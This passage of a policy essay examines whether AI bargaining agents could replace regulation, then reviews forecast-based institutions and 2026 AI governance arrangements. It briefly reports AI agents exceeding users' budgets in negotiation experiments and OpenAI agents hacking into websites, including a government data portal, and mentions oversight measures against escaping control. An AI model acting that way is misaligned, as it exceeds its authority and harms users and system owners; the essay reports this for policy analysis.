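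*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where firms cannot hold a complete coalition together "even with costless negotiation". If AI companies agreed to slow down together, each would face the same temptation to keep going while the others slowed down.

### What bargaining clubs repair

Krier's bargaining clubs solve one problem by letting homeowners refuse a developer together. Software combines the owners' private minimum prices into a single offer. Without a club, a developer can buy out a street one house at a time. Each sale makes the street less pleasant for the remaining owners, so they accept lower prices, and the developer may complete a project that does the owners more harm than it is worth. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* analyses inefficient deals of this kind, in which one person's contract worsens another's alternatives.

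But a club that needs everyone's consent still fails in the factory example, even if all ten residents enter their minimum honestly. Krier would pay everyone the same price, so it has to satisfy the most reluctant resident, whose minimum averages about 0.91. Ten payments of 0.91 come to 9.1, but the expansion is worth only 6. The deal goes through only if nobody's minimum is above 0.6, and the chance of that is still 0.6%. The club could instead pay each resident their own minimum, about 5 in total, but then everyone would gain by exaggerating.

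The club could vote instead. As the table shows, a majority of 100 residents would almost certainly accept 0.6 each. But the roughly four in ten residents whose costs exceed 0.6 would be worse off. Lehrer and Neeman prove more generally that, under procedures that treat everyone alike, bargaining either changes almost nothing or overrides some people's rights as the group grows.

People could also join a club before they know how any particular project would affect them. The club could use procedures that economists designed in the 1970s, which lead members to report their preferences honestly, produce efficient decisions and need no subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that somebody who already knows their preferences may expect to lose by taking part, so these procedures work only if members can't walk away later. Homeowners' associations already work a little like this, since buyers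 accept the rules along with the house. Joining is voluntary, but members can't later refuse a project, and people who know they are unusually sensitive to noise or smoke may never join.

Krier's tax on declared values has a similar effect. At 1% a year, an owner who adds $100,000 to the declared value pays an extra $1,000 a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that a developer will pay the higher price, exaggerating brings in an average of $5,000 a year, which is more than the tax. If the chance is 0.5%, it brings in only $500, and exaggerating loses money. The tax therefore deters exaggeration only if its rate is at least as high as the yearly chance of a deal, which varies from street to street. Honest owners would pay the tax too. Someone who wouldn't leave a $500,000 home for less than $2 million would owe $20,000 a year for declaring that value.

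Krier proposes that a group that blocks a building should have to compensate tenants. The tenants' agents would then have a reason to exaggerate the losses, and somebody would have to judge their claims.

These schemes reduce holdouts mainly by weakening each individual's veto. This may be good policy, and governments already do something similar when they force landowners to sell for a railway. But the decision is then a collective one backed by law, and voters will disagree about how easily it should override a reluctant owner.

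AI could weaken the impossibility results. Lehrer and Neeman leave out procedures that set each person's payment using what specific neighbours know about them, partly because tracking all those relationships would take too much work. AI agents might be able to track them, and could then catch a resident who claims to hate noise but hosts a party every week. But the agents would have to watch people closely and share what they saw, which is hard to reconcile with Krier's promise to keep preferences private.

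### Starting rights and unequal wealth

Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries. This is sensible for noise and smoke, but courts are still deciding many of the rights that matter for AI. Shahidi and colleagues describe a dispute between websites and companies that provide AI agents. The websites object that agents take the value of their data without helping to pay for it, while the agent companies can see blocking as an attempt to monopolise access. Until a court or legislature decides who is right, neither side knows who should pay whom.

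Easier bargaining also makes it easier to extract money through threats. Suppose the law allows loud parties until 11 pm, so a neighbour who wants quiet before then has to pay the host. A host could announce a party every evening to collect the payments. Today the haggling would hardly be worth the trouble, but an AI agent could do it on every street in a city. A law would have to ban such threats or limit the noise itself.

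Krier recognises that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. He would let basic rights and contract law settle while rules on noise and parking stay open to negotiation, but somebody still has to decide which rights belong in which group.

Unequal wealth affects both what people can offer and how well their agents negotiate. If a rich resident would pay $500 for a quiet evening and a poor night-shift worker could pay only $50, the rich resident will get the evening through bargaining, even if the worker needs it more. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, which would help people who otherwise couldn't bargain at all but would not give the worker more money to bid.

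Krier also observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But agents, unlike phones, can be used against each other. In a dispute over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a better agent could matter even if the basic one is very good. Shahidi and colleagues think the gap between better and basic agents may stay small because software is cheap to copy. But if agents negotiate better with more computing power, a good one could cost more when the stakes are higher.

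### Promises that nobody can enforce

The economist Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the model of cautious AI adoption, explained in 2003 why the "political Coase theorem" fails. According to this theorem, rulers and citizens would agree on the policies that produce the most wealth and then divide the gains. Suppose a ruler blocks a technology worth $100 million a year to the citizens because it would strengthen his opponents, and he would lose power that he values at $30 million a year. The citizens could offer him $40 million a year to allow it, and both sides would gain. But once he has lost power, they can stop paying. If he keeps his power, he can take their money and seize the profits as well. Neither side can trust the other, because there is no court above the ruler to enforce the deal.

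Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make it politically damaging for a government to break its promises. These could help where voters and judges can already punish a government, but a ruler who controls the auditing software can switch it off.

Private parties can enforce deals in court, and Krier proposes automated escrow and reputation systems for deals too small to justify a lawsuit. Escrow works well when software can observe the result, such as whether a truck entered a street, but badly when people dispute the facts, such as whether a factory's fumes made somebody ill.

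Another problem arises when one side has to invest before the price is final. Suppose a studio spends $30,000 building equipment that only one customer can use, and the customer values it at $50,000. After that, the customer can offer $20,000, and the studio may accept because it would otherwise get nothing. Economists call this hold-up. A studio that expects hold-up won't build the equipment, even though both sides would have gained at any price between $30,000 and $50,000.

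*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether hold-up can be prevented by an option, which gives one side the right to trade on terms agreed in advance. Before bargaining, an AI agent chooses how much to invest in something whose cost it can't recover, such as tracking equipment built permanently into a film studio's walls. As the title indicates, options that the agents could renegotiate did not prevent hold-up. Fast renegotiation may even make it worse, because a promised price becomes easier to reopen.

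Sharing information can also require a promise. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow noted that buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that AI agents can reduce differences in what each side knows, but that people still can't credibly promise not to exploit what they learn. Unlike a human negotiator, a software agent could delete the information afterwards, but the other side would still need proof that nobody had kept a copy.

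### People who can't bargain and losses nobody can pay

Parents can bargain on behalf of a child with asthma, but nobody can ask people who will be born in 2060 what they want. Even if an agent spoke for these future people, they couldn't pay a polluter today or approve the price. A government could appoint a trustee for them, but the trustee's authority would come from the law, not from their consent.

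Other victims are alive but impossible to identify in advance. A company that releases an AI model, for example, doesn't know whom others will use it to defraud. To bargain with the victims beforehand, the company would need the consent of everyone who might be defrauded, and unanimous consent becomes less likely as the group grows.

Some losses are also too large for anyone to pay. In the earlier example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage. Its promise to compensate people would be almost worthless, and an escrow account that covered the damage would have to hold 200 times the company's value.

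Krier would have the state forbid actions that threaten civilisation, but this leaves difficult cases below that threshold. An AI agent that could cause a $50 billion failure in the banking system would not threaten civilisation, yet few companies could pay for the damage. The state would have to decide whether to ban or price that risk, and people who disagree about AI forecasts would disagree about this too.

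### What happens when AI agents bargain

Experiments so far have mostly covered ordinary buying and selling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. When the customer agents had ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Agents that can easily compare thousands of offers will not necessarily do so. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

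Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over real consumer products. Some models got much better deals for their users than others did. Some agents also spent more than their user's budget or accepted unreasonable terms. A person would have to notice and undo these mistakes, and checking an agent's work is itself a transaction cost, though probably a falling one.

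In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models used real money to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions in which models of different strength represented different people. The stronger models got better results, but the people with weaker ones did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. This is a problem for Krier's argument that users will quickly abandon poor agents, since they would first have to know that their agent was poor.

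The employees were volunteers who worked together and traded for small sums, so they had little reason to cheat. The experiment is good evidence that agents can handle casual sales, but it isn't evidence of how they would behave in a bitter dispute over a building. Contracts may be harder to automate than sales. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which agents write their own agreements about how to cooperate, and calls agents' use of contracts they negotiate and carry out themselves "largely unexplored".

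None of these experiments tested the hard cases for policy, in which hundreds of residents each hold a veto or a deal might harm third parties. A fall in the cost of selling a used bicycle is weak evidence that bargaining among neighbours could replace a pollution law.

### When low costs make a market worse

Some transaction costs are useful because the effort involved signals something about the person who makes it. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant was able and interested, since writing it took time. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire freelancers, and measured how closely each application fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards.

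Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is a simulation of an extreme case, and employers may find other signals, such as interviews or short tests. But those take time, which would offset part of the effort that AI saved in writing applications.

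The same thing could happen in bargaining over noise or buildings. Someone who spends an evening at a planning meeting shows that they care about the result. If people can have AI agents file objections with no effort or expense, a council that receives 10,000 objections learns much less about how strongly people feel. Payments would restore some of that information, but how much people will pay depends partly on their wealth.

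Messages that take little effort to send also cause congestion. An employer who spends five minutes on each application needs about four hours to review 50 and 83 hours to review 1,000. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond by restoring some costs, such as a fee for each post. They also warn that one person could use agents to create many false identities. In a bargaining club that votes, a developer could pose as 100 residents. Iris scans or digital IDs could prevent this, but they would require wide adoption and add transaction costs of their own.

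Sellers may respond to AI shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely did not happen. If products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and become less willing to switch. Agents could strengthen this effect by matching products to people more closely. Agents that reveal buyers' detailed preferences may also help a seller charge each customer a different price.

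### Which rules could bargaining replace?

Policy can't safely assume that transaction costs will fall to zero. Very low costs would still make some rules unnecessary, especially where few people are involved or where many buyers and sellers compete.

| Problem | Could cheap bargaining replace rules? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, rentals and freelance work | Often, apart from rules on fraud and market power | People can turn to somebody else |
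| Noise or parking between a few neighbours | Often, once the law says who holds the right | Losses are small and easy to observe |
| A factory or building that affects a district | Only alongside a legal limit or a collective decision | Residents' costs are private, and each veto can block the deal |
| Restraint among competing firms | Rarely | Staying out pays better than joining |
| Harm to unknown victims or future generations | No | They can't agree to the deal |
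| Catastrophic risks | No | Nobody can pay for the loss |
| Limits on a government's own power | No | No outside court can enforce the bargain |

Specialists disagree about how far the Coase theorem applies in practice. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that several environmental economics textbooks stress the theorem's restrictive assumptions, while three present bargaining over property rights as a workable policy. AI agents strengthen the case for bargaining in local disputes, but much less so for regional air pollution, where the number of people involved is a large part of the problem.

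For disputes in the first two rows, a legislature doesn't have to forecast how far transaction costs will fall. It can keep a noise limit, for example, but let the people protected by the limit sell exemptions. Neighbours will bargain their way around the limit whenever that suits them all, if agents make these deals reliable and inexpensive. If agents turn out to be expensive, easily fooled or unpopular, the limit will still protect people who never bargain.

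## What happened to past institutions that were built on forecasts?

A noise limit with exemptions for sale works whether or not AI makes bargaining easy. But many laws and institutions rest on a speculative premise, a forecast that lacks strong evidence but on which their usefulness depends. Governments have acted on such forecasts about seabed mining, tape recorders, gene splicing and nuclear power, with very different results. They have also been slow to prepare when official forecasts lagged behind events, as with solar power and COVID-19.

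### Sharing out the wealth of the deep seabed

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of rock on the floor of the deep Pacific that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the mid-1960s, people predicted "untold wealth" from them, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Introduction to Part XI of UNCLOS and the 1994 Agreement* (2022). John Mero, an early promoter of mining them, wrote in 1977 that nodules would be in "full scale economic production" within five to ten years (quoted in Löf, Ericsson and Löf, *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries*, 2022). Many people had reason to believe him, because the Club of Rome had warned of metal shortages in 1972 and former colonies were taking control of their mines. US senator Lee Metcalf promoted the seabed as an alternative to mining on land (Carboex, *An ocean of possibilities*, 2025).

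Diplomats then wrote rules for the industry. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers almost everything people do at sea, and its longest part deals with seabed mining. It set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining in international waters and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and required mining companies to share their technology.

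Interest in the industry faded in the 1980s, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Löf and colleagues mainly blame unproven technology, which keeps costs above those of mines on land. Yet the mining rules delayed the rest of the convention. Of the 61 states that had ratified it by 1994, only Iceland, the former Yugoslavia and Malta were outside the developing world. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1994) explains that industrialised countries stayed out because they considered the mining arrangements "dirigiste, bureaucratic and extremely costly".

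Governments corrected the mistake with a second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994). They acknowledged the "prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining", dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, and postponed the Enterprise. They also adopted an "evolutionary approach", under which the Authority grows only as mining develops. For example, another committee does the work of the Authority's economic planning commission until the Authority's council decides otherwise or approves the first mine. Exploration contracts last 15 years, and companies can get five-year extensions if economic conditions don't yet justify mining.

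This was a sensible repair, but the Authority now has the opposite problem, because interest in mining has returned before its rules are ready. It has been working on them since 2014. In 2021 the island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish, but the Authority missed the deadline. Its council again failed to agree in July 2026 and will resume talks in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause. It also reports that many companies are spending less on exploration than planned and blame the missing rules.

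In 2025, without waiting for the Authority's rules, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to the United States, which never joined the convention, for a permit to mine in international waters. The firm expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In 2022 the Authority had called the absence of such unilateral claims "an important sign of the success of the regime". Commercial mining may start before diplomats finish the rules they began working on about sixty years ago.

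### Taxing the digital tape recorder

In the late 1980s, electronics companies developed digital audio tape recorders, which could copy music without losing quality. The music industry expected sales to fall drastically, according to DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*. (DisCo is the blog of a technology trade group that argued in court for a narrow reading of that act.) In 1990, Congress considered a bill that would have required recorders to limit copying. Kraut's *The Audio Home Recording Act* (1992) recounts that the bill failed after songwriters asked for royalties and engineers testified that people could easily get around the limit.

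Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes the bargain in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Consumers gained the right to copy music for personal use, and musicians and record companies received a levy on digital recorders. Each recorder also had to include a lock that allowed copies of an original recording but not copies of those copies.

Few Americans bought the recorders. They copied music on computers instead. DisCo's *Resisting Expansion of the Audio Home Recording Act in AARC v. Denso* explains that the negotiators had deliberately left computers out of the law to reach a deal. *Digital Music Piracy* (2000), a law review article, called the royalty fund "somewhat ineffectual" as a result. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. American sales of recorded music peaked that year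 and roughly halved over the next fifteen years, though economists disagree about how much of the fall copying caused.

The music industry was at least partly right about the danger, although LawAI treats the Act as a failure of foresight. The industry was wrong about which machine people would use. The Act's narrow definitions made it useless within a few years, but they kept it from doing much harm. If Congress had included computers, the levy and the compulsory locks could have applied to every PC sold while the internet was spreading.

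The Act left officials little room to correct it. They could approve a different copy-control system, but they couldn't extend the law to a new kind of device. Congress never did either, and the law is still in force.

### Splicing genes after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Nobody knew how likely this was. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked other scientists to pause the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them safely.

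They recommended that laboratories match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this recommendation into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned a few experiments.

Scientists then tested whether the fear was justified. Infectious disease specialists meeting in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. In 1979 an NIH team reported on bacteria to which it had added the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria almost never infected mice, even though the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no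 special approval. This research is not known to have caused any epidemic.

The NIH could relax the guidelines quickly because they were conditions attached to its grants. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977, but none passed. If one had become law, the rules would probably have taken much longer to change. But companies without NIH money followed the guidelines only voluntarily, and many of the scientists who argued for looser rules stood to benefit from the change.

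The guidelines briefly delayed some research. The delay seems reasonable, but only because researchers used the few years it gave them to run experiments on whether a frightening possibility was real.

### Regulating nuclear power

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. Planners assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles demand every ten years.

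The government first promoted the industry and then tried to control it. In 1957 Congress limited how much reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the job of regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In 2000 the United States had just over 100 reactors. After 1973, demand for electricity grew less than half as fast as planners had assumed, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities were cancelling reactor orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors also cost far more than their builders had promised, and people still disagree about why.

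There is good evidence that regulation helped make nuclear power uncompetitive, since new safety rules often forced builders to redo work on half-finished plants. Winter and Bullock's estimate of hundreds of thousands of deaths from other power stations' pollution goes further and assumes that regulation was the cause. But a 2020 study of American construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings later more than doubled, and safety rules explained only part of that.

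The government has also tried to make licensing easier, with disappointing results. In 1989 the Commission introduced a single licence for building and running a reactor, so that owners would not need two separate approvals. The first two reactors completed under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Regulation probably made American reactors significantly more expensive, but nobody has shown that they would have been cheap under lighter regulation.

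The Commission had the same incentive to be cautious as the drug regulators in Dickinson's argument, and it found adding rules easier than removing them. Until 2024, Congress had not told it to pursue safety without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power.

### Underestimating solar power and COVID-19

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year. LawAI points out that for more than a decade the agency repeatedly projected that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. At that rate an industry becomes about nine times as large in ten years. Many readers used the projections as forecasts, though the agency has replied that they are not, because some show what would happen if governments adopted no new policies.

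Electricity grids were not ready for the growth. In 2023 the agency reported that renewable projects totaling at least 3,000 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection. New transmission lines can take 5 to 15 years to plan and build, while a solar farm usually takes less than five. Better projections would have given grid companies a reason to start earlier, but they would not have removed the queue, because slow permits and local opposition also caused delays.

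With COVID-19, governments had weeks to respond instead of years. In early 2020, some epidemiologists played down the disease because it was then less common than flu, but that comparison left out how fast it was spreading. If cases double every three days, they multiply by five in a week and by 128 in three weeks.

Britain's pandemic plan was for influenza, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Inquiry's second report, in 2025, cited modelling that suggests a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a lockdown, but even a much smaller number would mean that the week's delay did serious harm.

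In the United States, the main public health agency sent out faulty test kits. Until 29 February 2020, drug regulators required hospital laboratories to get approval before using their own tests. In this case, the government had both too little capacity and too much regulation.

### How a wrong premise does damage

Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices much harder or more expensive. LawAI warns that regulation is more path-dependent than people expect, and Dickinson makes a similar point in arguing for restraint. The cases show several ways this happens.

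People organise around an institution and then defend or extend it. The home recording law is the clearest example. Musicians and record companies formed the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies to collect the levy. In July 2014, long after digital tape had failed, the Alliance sued General Motors, Ford and their suppliers over car stereos that copied CDs onto a hard drive (Edwards, 2020). The carmakers spent more than five years in court over a law that Congress had written for a different machine. *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies Inc. v. DENSO International America Inc* (Long, 2020) explains that the Alliance lost because the drives did not contain only sounds. DisCo argues that a win could have brought fees and technical restrictions to laptops and smartphones.

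Rules can also outlast the conditions that justified them, and an obsolete law that has looked harmless for decades can become important when somebody finds a new use for it. Congress passed the 1957 limit on nuclear liability as a ten-year measure to help a new industry get started, and has renewed it ever since, most recently in 2024, when it extended the limit to 2065. The Metals Company has applied for its US seabed mining permit under a 1980 law that Congress intended as a temporary arrangement until a treaty was in place. That law lay almost unused for 45 years, until President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it.

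A wrong premise can take attention from real problems. The convention's rules on shipping, fishing and pollution took 12 years to come into force while diplomats argued about the profits from mines that did not exist. Many states followed some of those rules anyway. By contrast, the home recording law occupied a few lobbyists and judges and probably distracted hardly anyone else.

Finally, an institution can lose credibility. The Seabed Authority has missed so many deadlines that people now doubt it can control the industry it was set up to regulate. Hong (2026) reports in *Beyond the Mining Code* that attention is shifting from the rules to whether anyone will trust the Authority's decisions. In July 2026 its council extended an exploration contract held by a Metals Company subsidiary by five years, even though a sister company was asking the United States for permission to mine much of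 the same area. A veteran delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that mining without agreed international rules "can no longer be ruled out".

Underreacting also damages credibility. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, and about five weeks later the government recommended wearing them. Officials had reasons for both statements, including a shortage of masks for hospitals, but the reversal made later advice easier to dismiss.

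### How far do these cases support a general rule?

A handful of cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Writers also choose them with hindsight, usually to support a position. LawAI cites the home recording law and nuclear power to argue against strict early rules. Dickinson's history of needless alarm includes novels, comic books, radio and video games. A list of asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco would suggest the opposite lesson.

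LawAI cites early responses to COVID-19 as a failure to understand exponential growth, while Reuel and Undheim list pandemic policy among the successes of adaptive governance. Both can be right, because governments reacted late and then revised their policies often.

A few researchers have tried to count cases instead of choosing examples. For a 2013 volume published by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment. They found only four in which regulators had acted against a risk that later proved not to exist. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The low count is evidence against the idea that most regulation of uncertain risks is a mistake. But the volume's purpose was to draw lessons from ignored warnings,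 and Hansen and Tickner did not count cases in which scientists were still debating the risk. Their list also covered claims about harm, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of wealth, such as those for seabed mining.

Forecasts that come true attract less attention than forecasts that fail. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit gases that scientists expected to destroy the ozone layer. The scientists were right, and the treaty worked. Few people cite it as an institution built on a forecast, so lists of such institutions make forecasts look worse than they are.

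Success is also hard to identify. If nothing bad happens after a government takes precautions, either the danger was never real or the precautions worked. Experiments largely settled the question for recombinant DNA, but nobody can rerun the last fifty years of nuclear power under weaker safety rules to see whether there would have been more accidents.

### Why some institutions adjusted and others did not

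| Case | Who could correct the mistake | When a major correction came |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Governments, by a new treaty | After 12 years |
| Home recording | Congress | Never |
| Recombinant DNA | The NIH | After about two and a half years |
| Nuclear licensing | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, within limits set by Congress | After 15 years, with disputed results |
| Solar projections | The International Energy Agency | After more than a decade |
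| COVID-19 | Ministers and health agencies | After several weeks |

The recombinant DNA guidelines changed the fastest of the four sets of rules, and an agency could revise them without new legislation. The Montreal Protocol has a similar advantage, since a two-thirds vote of its members can tighten limits on gases it already covers. Changing the seabed rules required a treaty, which governments agreed to mainly because the industrialised countries would not ratify the convention without it.

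The power to revise is not enough, though. The International Energy Agency could have corrected its solar projections in any year, but for a long time it kept repeating the same error. A scheduled review helps only if the reviewers compare their last prediction with what happened and ask why they were wrong. The biologists did something like this when they tested the danger directly.

What a rule refers to also matters. The NIH guidelines classified experiments by risk, so officials could move an experiment to a lower level when evidence showed it was safe. The home recording law referred to a type of machine, so when people switched to another machine, the law didn't cover it, regardless of the evidence about copying.

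The time available also differs. Biologists could spend years on tests because their experiments had stopped or moved into secure laboratories. When cases of a disease double every three days, a government can use only what it has already prepared. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 around 20 January 2020. South Korea approved a company's test on 4 February, under an emergency procedure created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

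## Which of today's AI institutions depend on a contested forecast?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. No such AI exists yet, so the order made a forecast part of the government's terminology. Officials also had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That definition could be broad enough to include today's chatbots, or it could keep the usual meaning and cover no existing system.

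An institution's name is easy to change, so it matters less than whether the institution would still be useful if the forecast behind it turned out wrong. Three of the arrangements in the table already exist, at least on paper. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promised to check their own models. The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior US officials who coordinate AI policy, and the US–China AI dialogue is a series of talks about the technology's risks. Two AI companies have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. The other arrangements are proposals. The table's entries are judgements, using the same three scenarios as the earlier examples.

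| Arrangement | Forecast it relies on | If AI stalls | If change is gradual | If change is rapid | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary checks will keep up with the danger | Small auditing bills | Auditors gain practice | Nobody can make a company comply | Very easily, by any signatory |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution | Some wasted official time | Agencies coordinate better | Helps only if officials can act quickly | Easily, by the president |
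| US–China AI dialogue | AI incidents could cause a crisis between states | Almost no cost | Shared testing methods | Could keep a misunderstanding from escalating | Easily, by either government |
| Embedded evaluators | Dangers will appear inside laboratories first | Salaries and some risk of leaks | Earlier evidence for regulators | Outsiders learn of a danger in time to warn others | Easily, by the company |
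| International means of slowing AI | AI may escape control before anyone can make it safe | Inspection costs, plus lost benefits if governments use it | The same costs, but more time for research | Could prevent a catastrophe if all the leading countries join | Slowly, as with the seabed treaty |
| Federal block on state AI laws | Congress will act before serious new harms appear | Lower compliance costs, with some harms left unaddressed | Larger savings and larger gaps | States cannot respond | Only by Congress, unless it expires |
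| US government project to build superintelligence | Superintelligence will arrive within years and decide who dominates | Up to trillions of dollars wasted | Much of the money wasted, and private research disrupted | Might secure an American lead, or start a conflict | With great difficulty |

The companies or governments that an arrangement should restrain can often end it. As a result, the arrangements that would be least burdensome if AI stalled also tend to restrain least if it accelerated. The US–China dialogue and embedded evaluators come closest to avoiding this trade-off because they mainly produce information, which takes few resources to collect and could be very valuable in an emergency.

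### The White House Accord

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord with Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from breaking into other people's systems. A company team would make sure these controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings.

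The accord makes sense if dangers grow slowly enough for voluntary checks to keep up. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. That is four months after the signing, and Anthropic estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months.

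Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. If one auditor approved a model and another rejected a similar one, outsiders could not easily tell whether the models or the methods differed. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might solve this, but cooperation among competitors carries antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

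If AI keeps improving gradually, the accord could do some good, because legislators could see which checks work and then require them. If AI improves rapidly, the accord would depend on companies keeping a promise that hurt their business while their rivals caught up. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause suggests this would be hard.

### The Super Intelligence Force

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, he said many people expect AI to affect human development more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). This is close to the definition of transformative AI, so the Force's premise is unusually explicit. But it forecasts the size of the change, not its speed, and the Industrial Revolution took generations.

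Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other senior officials. They are to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early 2027. By mid-October the Force had also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

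In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to deal with the Force and coordinate AI cases. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's duties include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

If the premise is wrong, little is lost by writing a report and holding some meetings. If it is right, a great deal depends on what officials conclude from it. Someone who expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution could want either strict rules or faster development. Trump has given the Force the aim of keeping America ahead of the world, so its members may find it harder to recommend a slowdown, even if the incident reports support one.

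### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

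The channel is the least speculative arrangement in the table because neither side needs to believe in superintelligence for it to be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents got into a Chinese power network in the same way, officials in Washington would need a fast, believable way to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would do this now.

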